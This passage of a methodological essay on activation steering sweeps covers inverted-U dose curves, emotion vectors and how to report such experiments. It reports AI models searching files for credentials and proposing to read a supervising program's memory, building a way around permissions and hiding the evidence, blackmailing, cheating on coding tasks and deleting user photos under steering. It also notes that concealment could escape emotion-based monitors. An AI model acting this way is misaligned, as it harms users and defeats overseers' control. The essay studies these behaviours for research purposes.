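| Carries it out (%) | 19 | 45 | 40 | 10 |

The outcome has a peak although both of the processes behind it rise at every step.

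Counting outcomes alone can't distinguish this from the three-action example, because refusal could replace exposure as the action with the largest push. The model's reasoning is more informative. If the brake explanation is right, the model should mention the forbidden act in its reasoning more often as it commits the act less often. At a negative dose, the model should not mention the act in its reasoning at all, as in the credential search.

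The unsteered session suggests that the "unsafe and risky code" feature restrains the model only when it is strongly active. When the model reported that it had no credentials, the user replied that the model had managed before, and it began looking through files and running processes for a way in. The feature was active intermittently throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory of the program that supervised it, but the model went ahead anyway. Features for persistence after failure and for finding a reward were also active, and Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the job outweighed the assessment of risk.

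This feature can be active at its natural level while the model does what the feature represents. Only steering showed that a stronger activation would have led to refusal. A developer who uses the feature to monitor for this behavior should treat a high reading as a warning, even though the model refuses at the far end of the steering curve.

### When the text stops making sense

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, steered 25 open-weight models from five families along a pain direction and found the same sequence of changes in each. They built the direction from sentences about pain minus sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral facts. They added it at one layer while the models continued prompts that ended with "I feel:" after an everyday statement, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer.

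At negative doses the models described themselves as calm or concerned. At a small positive dose they expressed distress, such as feeling trapped or suffocated, and at a larger one they wrote long lists of personal failings, calling themselves worthless or failures. At the top dose most of the models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. Some started doing this at a coefficient of 1, others only at 2 or 3.

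This ladder contains several different inverted Us. The share of replies about feeling trapped would probably peak at a lower dose than the share about being worthless, and both would fall once the text turned to nonsense. Averaging across models would also make a series of abrupt collapses look like a gentle decline. But the doses are very large. Tagliabue and colleagues chose each model's layer so that a coefficient of 1 added about 0.6 times the length of the residual stream, which is twelve times the usual dose of 0.05 in Sonnet. The ladder is a good guide to the order in which things go wrong, but not to what happens at the usual dose.

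A model can also break down in ways that a coherence score misses. In another experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered models a choice between two buttons. The main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which they had first fine-tuned not to answer every question about its state with a denial. At a coefficient of 1, it chose to delete the user's photos, rather than press a button that did nothing, in 75 per cent of trials. It never did so without steering, and did so in 13 per cent of trials when steered with random vectors of the same length. Its factual accuracy was intact, with 138 correct answers out of 200 compared with 137 unsteered.

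Tagliabue and colleagues don't interpret these choices as a preference for harm, though they look like those of a capable model that has acquired one. When the researchers asked separately which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, the vector seems to have pushed the model toward the harmful button regardless of the question. The model never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

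The useful range of doses was also narrow. At half the coefficient, most choices stayed close to the unsteered ones, and at one and a half times the coefficient, they depended on which button came first in the list. A bend near the top of such a range would be very weak evidence of how much weight the model gives to the user's photos. Swapping the order of the options and reversing the question at every dose would reveal both problems with a few extra runs.

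Bas and Novak found an inverted U across a much wider set of behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including pirates, vegans, Marie Curie, personality traits, deception and formatting habits, at coefficients from 1 to 20. The judge model's score for the target trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while its scores for coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering, perhaps because habits such as putting double spaces between sentences don't require a coherent reply.

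Coherence was already falling before the trait peaked, so the trait seems to have faded because the replies were becoming incoherent. Two details of the study make the exact curves less certain. The researchers treated a score as missing if the model refused or the judge gave no clear number, so the averages at high coefficients may cover only replies coherent enough to grade. The paper is also inconsistent about which kinds of behaviour respond best. In its dose analysis, personas peak higher than personality traits, but in its comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 out of 100 and personas 67.1.

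This inverted U seems to contradict the S-shaped concept curves in the theory of steering strength, which never turn down. The judges' instructions may explain the difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judges to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, while Bas and Novak asked how far the reply displayed the trait. A reply that just repeated the word "rage" would satisfy the first judge but might well fail the second, so the same replies could produce either curve depending on the judge.

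A judge's mistakes can also produce a bend in the curve that doesn't reflect the replies themselves. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. At low strengths the model was writing words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Adding examples of such near misses to the judge's instructions removed most of the early rise. The researchers doubt that replacing the yes-or-no judgement with a graded score would have solved the problem, because the judge would still have given the near misses a partial score.

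### Emotion vectors as stand-ins for situations

Sometimes the reversal appears between two tests rather than within one curve. Adding the "desperate" vector made Sonnet misbehave more, while adding the "frustration" vector made Mythos Preview less destructive. Peiris attributes such conflicts to emotion vectors acting as proxies for situations.

The argument starts from how researchers build the vectors. They derive a desperation vector from stories about desperate characters, who have usually run out of options. The vector will therefore contain whatever the model uses to represent a lack of options, whether or not the model also represents desperation. On Peiris's account, the model then completes the pattern that fits the situation. It takes extreme measures when few options are left, and it acts decisively and may overstep when it has a clear path and the tools to follow it.

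This could reverse an effect without any change in the underlying mechanism. In a made-up example, a given dose of "desperate" adds 4 units of "few options left" and 1 unit of "something is wrong here", while the same dose of "frustrated" adds 1 unit of the first and 4 of the second. In an impossible coding task, each unit of "few options left" raises cheating by 10 points and each unit of "something is wrong here" lowers it by 2. In a session where the danger is a hasty deletion, each unit of "few options left" raises deletions by 2 points and each unit of "something is wrong here" lowers them by 8.

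| Vector | Change in cheating | Change in deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | +38 | 0 |
| Frustrated | +2 | −30 |

Measuring the two remaining cells would show whether the vectors or the tests cause the reversal. A researcher who saw only the +38 and the −30 might conclude that negative emotions have contradictory effects.

As an example of a misleading label, Peiris cites the readings of emotion vectors on tasks that Claude models preferred. These readings correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model, but with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors were tracking engagement more than pleasure. The example is a fair warning against taking vector names literally, though engagement is neither an emotion nor a situation.

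The main reply is Anthropic's own view that negative vectors make the model stop and think. Anthropic compares this to how people tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when their mood is low. This view explains, without assuming any hidden situations, why frustration helps in one test, but it doesn't explain why desperation worsens results in the other.

A defender of the emotional account can add that emotions differ in more than pleasantness. Peiris's objection that such an account is hard to refute is much weaker if researchers make their predictions before the experiment, and they can draw some from psychology. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe anger as moving people to confront, fear as moving them to avoid or flee, and guilt as moving them to repair the damage. A researcher could therefore predict that "guilty" steering should make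 a model own up to a shortcut and that "afraid" steering should make it avoid risky commands, neither of which follows from valence and arousal alone.

Peiris proposes several tests that need only existing transcripts. In one of the episodes where Mythos Preview covered its tracks, a text readout of its activations described escalating excitement as it built a way around its permissions, then purely strategic thinking as it hid the evidence. If functional emotions were driving the behaviour, the emotion readings should persist through both phases. If the readings only track situations, they should go flat when the hiding starts, while SAE features for concealment stay active. A related check, which needs no new runs, compares the directions of the concealment features with those of the 171 emotion vectors. An emotion-based monitor would miss any concealment feature at right angles to all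 of those vectors.

If the readings were flat, an alarm based on emotion vectors would miss concealment, but desperation could still play a part in cheating. Another test for that, from Peiris, is whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they do, or if both rise together, desperation would be a by-product. Timing seems weak evidence here, because a signal that starts later can still add to the effect, and the steering results show that adding the "desperate" vector raises cheating by itself.

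Steering could settle more. A researcher could build a vector u from unemotional texts about running out of options, such as a chess program with one legal move left or a delivery route on which every road is closed, minus matched texts with many options. After scaling u to length 1, the part of the "desperate" vector v that has nothing to do with it is

v − (v · u)u.

The researcher would run one sweep with u and one with this remainder, scaling both vectors to the same length. If the situational account is right, u should raise cheating and the remainder should have little effect. If the remainder causes most of the increase, desperation is more than a lack of options. A mixed result is quite likely, and would at least show how much each vector contributes.

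*When emotion descriptors fail*, a LessWrong post, suggests another possibility, that some emotion vectors serve functions in AI systems, such as reward hacking, with no clean human counterpart. If a vector acquired such a function during later training, it should affect cheating less in the pretrained model. Anthropic has already had the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview continue the same interrupted transcripts. The final version cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often, but took destructive actions slightly less often. Adding the "desperate" vector to both versions would show whether training had also changed the vector's effect.

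### What would point to an arousal-like optimum

Goldenberg and Gross hold that an emotion must do more than change the output. It must temporarily reorganise processing by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and shifting motivation. They argue that Sonnet's emotion vectors don't do this, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure, and that the vectors influence the output as any other feature of the context would.

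The standard is useful, but the conclusion seems premature. For each text, a transformer uses the residual stream to compute how much each token should draw on every earlier one. Steering could therefore narrow a model's attention without changing the network's structure. Some evidence suggests that steering also changes how quickly models decide, since emotion vectors altered how often Mythos Preview paused to think before acting.

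An arousal-like optimum would have to appear as a peak in task quality among coherent, finished answers, at a dose within the feature's natural range. Peaks from different prompts and vectors would also have to fall at the same measured arousal. For example, if a model works best at a measured arousal of 4, and a calm prompt starts it at 1 and an urgent prompt at 3, the best dose should raise arousal by 3 in the calm case and by 1 in the urgent one, whichever vector is used. A shift in the best dose isn't enough to show this, because in the three-action example the peak also moves with the unsteered probabilities of the actions. If the peaks fell at different arousal levels, that would be a serious problem for a fixed optimum, though perhaps not for every arousal account, since the peak also moved in people who had taken atomoxetine.

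The button experiment is slight evidence against arousal as the common cause, at least for harmful choices. With vectors of equal length, Qwen chose to delete the photos rather than do nothing in 3 per cent of trials under "fear" and 59 per cent under "sadness". Fear involves far more arousal than sadness, yet it had less effect than a random vector. But vectors of equal length may not change arousal equally, and the choice depended heavily on the alternative. When the other button turned on a lamp, Qwen chose deletion in only 10 per cent of trials under "sadness".

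The best evidence for an arousal-like optimum would be the mechanism itself. Easterbrook's idea that arousal narrows the range of cues translates fairly directly into a transformer. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights that a token gives to the earlier tokens, adding up to 1, then

e^(−Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ)

is the effective number of tokens it draws on. Four equal weights give 4, while weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 1.8. As the dose rises, this number should fall. Accuracy should improve on problems with one relevant fact among many distractors, and get worse on problems that need a dozen facts at once.

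Even this would only be a correlation, but in a model researchers can test the cause directly. They could apply the steering vector at the dose where quality peaks and force the attention weights back to their unsteered values. If the gain in quality disappeared, narrower attention would be a good explanation for it. If the gain remained, the peak would need another cause, even if the curve closely resembled the textbook one.

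## Writing up a sweep so that others can judge it

Most readers of a published sweep can't repeat it. They may lack the model's weights, the prompts or the money for thousands of runs, so they have to judge the curve from the write-up. Each item listed below needs only a sentence or two, and most fit in one appendix table.

### What to report

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Source of the vector, including the baseline texts, and the checks on it | Two vectors called "desperate" can represent different things |
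| Layers and token positions steered | Steering more layers or tokens delivers more than the nominal dose |
| Unit of dose | Nobody can compare a bare coefficient with another study's |
| Dose delivered, measured in the text and the activations | The represented state may change by more or less than the dose suggests |
| Every dose run, including zero | A missing dose can hide a peak or create one |
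| Runs and tasks at each dose, with sampling settings | Fifty runs of one task say less than one run each of fifty tasks |
| All outcome categories, including refusals and unusable answers | One harm can become rarer because a worse one has replaced it |
| Coherence at each dose | A falling curve may only show the model breaking down |
| Control vectors, with their own curves | Any push of that size might have the same effect |
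| Intervals that respect clustering | Treating repeats of one task as independent makes intervals too narrow |
| Test of shape | A significant parabola doesn't show that a curve turns |
| Decisions made before seeing the results | Noise nearly always contains a peak for someone who looks afterwards |

Token positions matter because the effects of steering continue after it is switched off. Berg and Kaiser had models write about two meaningless "zones" and steered them only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone the models would continue in, and the earlier steering still shifted the choice. Part of the effect came from the words the models had written. In five of the seven models, another part came from the stored results of earlier computations, since the choice shifted even when the text was identical in every condition. Researchers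 should therefore state whether the vector was on while the model read the prompt, while it reasoned and while it answered, because "steered during the task" is too vague.

The unsteered runs should go through the same steering code as the others, with the strength set to zero. Otherwise a difference in software could look like an effect of the first nonzero dose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses its zero-dose run to check whether the steering set-up gives the same responses as the software that produced the originals.

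The write-up should also describe any search for a good setting. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a story's tone between calm and storm, reports scoring 224 configurations at strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 and keeping eight. The search also showed that steering worked best at fairly high strengths, where coherence suffered. Readers who saw only the eight chosen configurations would have missed this trade-off.

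Reply length is worth reporting alongside coherence, because a longer reply has more room for a lie or a mistake. Herbster and colleagues found that steered replies were much shorter than the well-behaved baseline replies, so they also compared the first 50 tokens of each.

Reporting that random control vectors "had little effect" doesn't give readers enough to judge a sweep. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The random directions had, on average, 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect.

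The number of controls also limits what a test can show. If a researcher ranks one steering vector against B random ones, the p-value can't be lower than

1 / (B + 1).

Five random vectors give a rough idea of how much steering in any direction matters, but the lowest p-value they can produce is 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions of each of three kinds. After correction for three comparisons, the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they could not meet their threshold of 0.01. They used 320 of each kind in the main audit. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* lists the random seeds for its five control vectors, which takes one line and lets others rebuild them.

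Controls with shuffled labels should be reported with their cosine similarity to the real vector. Luo and colleagues rebuilt their vector 320 times, each time randomly reversing some of the example pairs used to make it. A quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a similarity above 0.5 to the original. Four had a bigger effect than the original, and all four had similarities above 0.8. A shuffled vector may therefore have an effect because it is nearly the same as the original.

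Their handling of advance decisions is a good model. They fixed the tests and thresholds first, kept failed and abandoned runs on record, and labelled the similarity analysis as post hoc. That analysis changed how they interpreted one negative result, but they left the result itself unchanged. They had also set a minimum score of 0.80 against human labels for their automatic judge. The judge scored 0.56, so they based their main conclusions about free-form answers on ratings from three people.

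### The Sonnet 4.5 blackmail sweep, item by item

The next table applies the list to the experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues raised Sonnet's blackmail rate by adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm". "Not given" means that an item is missing from the running text of the paper and its appendix. The researchers may well have done or recorded it anyway.

| Item | Stated in the text | To read off a figure | Not given |
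|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and checks | Story prompt, all 100 topics, sample stories, baseline, several checks | Detailed results of the checks | Whether the vectors came from the earlier snapshot used for blackmail |
| Layers and tokens | Steering "throughout" the test; a general default of one layer two-thirds of the way up | – | Whether the default covers this steering; whether it includes the prompt |
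| Unit of dose | Fraction of the stream's average length at that layer | – | Which texts the average comes from |
| Dose delivered | Transcripts that reflect the emotion | – | A measurement at each dose |
| Every dose run | Range of −0.1 to +0.1; rates at −0.05, 0 and +0.05 for two vectors | The other doses and rates | – |
| Runs and tasks | One scenario, printed in full | Error bars that hint at the number of runs | Runs per dose; whether the curves cover one scenario or several; sampling settings |
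| Outcome categories | Blackmail; exposure of the affair, in words | Blackmail rates | Rates of exposure, refusal and unusable answers; the grader's instructions |
| Coherence | – | – | A score at each dose |
| Control vectors | Other emotions; "deflection" vectors | Their curves | Random vectors |
| Intervals | Standard errors | Their size | Whether they allow for repeated runs of one prompt |
| Test of shape | The "angry" curve is "non-monotonic" | The curve itself | A test |
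| Advance decisions | A hypothesis about "desperate" and "calm" readings | – | Planned doses, vectors and outcomes |

The number of runs is the easiest gap to overlook, because the paper does mention six versions of the prompt with fifty runs each. Those figures describe the analysis of emotion readings, not the steering sweep. A reader can estimate the missing number from the error bars. If the runs are independent and p is the blackmail rate, then

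n ≈ p(1 − p) / SE².

At the unsteered blackmail rate of 22 per cent, a standard error of 5.9 points would mean about 50 runs, and one of 4.1 points about 100. The standard error formula fails at doses where no blackmail occurred, because it gives an error of zero. If those doses had 50 runs each, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

It is also unclear which scenario was used for the "angry" curve. In the transcript printed for a dose of +0.1, the model rages at a board that has abandoned "narrow American nationalism". No email in the printed scenario mentions this, and the new board in that scenario keeps the company's existing approach. The transcript probably comes from another version of the prompt. If it doesn't, the model invented this change, which would suggest that it was misreading its emails at that dose.

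The paper deserves credit for its controls, even though they don't include random vectors. Its deflection vectors come from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. Steering with them had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail, which is decent evidence that not every vector built from emotional text has a large effect. The paper also offers some evidence on coherence. In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only the few words naming an activity and asked the model to describe it. The descriptions stayed sensible at 0.1 and began to drift off the subject at 0.5. This evidence is indirect, because the blackmail runs were long and steered throughout.

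The paper also includes whole transcripts and plots every emotion vector the researchers tested on blackmail, so readers needn't worry that they are seeing only the ones that worked. The missing details don't seriously threaten the main finding, because the jump in blackmail under "desperate" is so large. They matter much more for the "angry" peak. Without the number of runs, the rate of exposure and a test of the curve's shape, that peak is a plausible observation with a good explanation from the transcripts, and researchers replicating the work should treat it as a hypothesis.

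### Two write-ups of one result

Both of these passages describe the same fictional sweep. The first could appear in an abstract:

> Moderate pressure improves performance, but too much impairs it, in line with the Yerkes-Dodson law.

The second takes longer:

> Adding the "desperate" vector to every token, at layer 40 of a 60-layer model, changed how many of 200 Python bug-fixing problems the model solved. The seven doses ran from −0.06 to +0.06 times the residual stream's average length, with one run per problem at each dose. The success rate rose from 50 per cent at −0.06 to 70 per cent at +0.02, where the researchers had predicted a peak, and fell to 53 per cent at +0.06. The 95 per cent intervals are 12 to 28 points for the rise and 10 to 24 for the fall. The peak was 2 points above the unsteered model's 68 per cent (95 per cent interval −3 to +7). Five random vectors of the same length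 lowered the rate by 5 to 9 points at +0.06, so general disturbance of the model's activations may explain part of the fall.

| The first version has | In place of | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "Pressure" | The "desperate" vector | Brings in deadlines, threats and workloads that nobody tested |
| "Moderate" | A dose of +0.02 | Implies a known scale of pressure with a middle |
| "Improves" | A gain of 2 points, with an interval that includes zero | Turns an uncertain difference into a benefit |
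| "Performance" | Bug-fixing problems solved | Extends the result to every kind of work |
| "Too much impairs it" | A fall at +0.06, part of which random vectors reproduced | Blames the emotion for all of the damage |
| "In line with the Yerkes-Dodson law" | A predicted peak on one set of problems | Makes one curve look like part of a long record |

"Improves" is the most misleading of these words. Of the 20-point rise, 18 points lie between −0.06 and zero, so the rise mostly shows that subtracting the vector did harm. The sweep gives no good reason to add the vector. A developer who read only the first version might start putting threats in prompts, much as managers came to cite an experiment on mice to defend stressful workplaces.

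### Wording rules

- Name the vector, not the state it is supposed to produce. Sofroniew and colleagues write at one point that "increased desperate vector activation" makes misconduct more likely, and at another that "increasing desperation provokes" it. Readers of the whole paper will know that both mean the same thing, but people who quote only the second probably won't. Anthropic's summary of the work manages the careful version in ordinary language when it suggests that "upweighting representations of calm" could reduce hacky code.

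- Name the outcome the grader scored. "Blackmailed the officer" is better than "became misaligned", which also covers harms that the grader didn't count.

- Say what the comparison is. "Higher at +0.02 than at −0.06" and "higher than without steering" are different claims, and "improved" could mean either.

- Say "within this range" and give both ends. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, the effect of the valence vector on Gemma-3-27B's choices shrank again at the largest doses. A sweep that stopped earlier would have missed this, and its authors could have described the effect as simply growing with the dose.

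- Don't cite the Yerkes-Dodson law as an explanation of a bend. Saying that a curve rises and falls "because of" the law only describes the curve twice. It is fair to cite the law as the source of a prediction, provided that the researcher made the prediction beforehand and reports whether it held. An explanation has to name something that changed as the curve turned, such as a rise in refusals or a loss of coherence, and give its rate at each dose.
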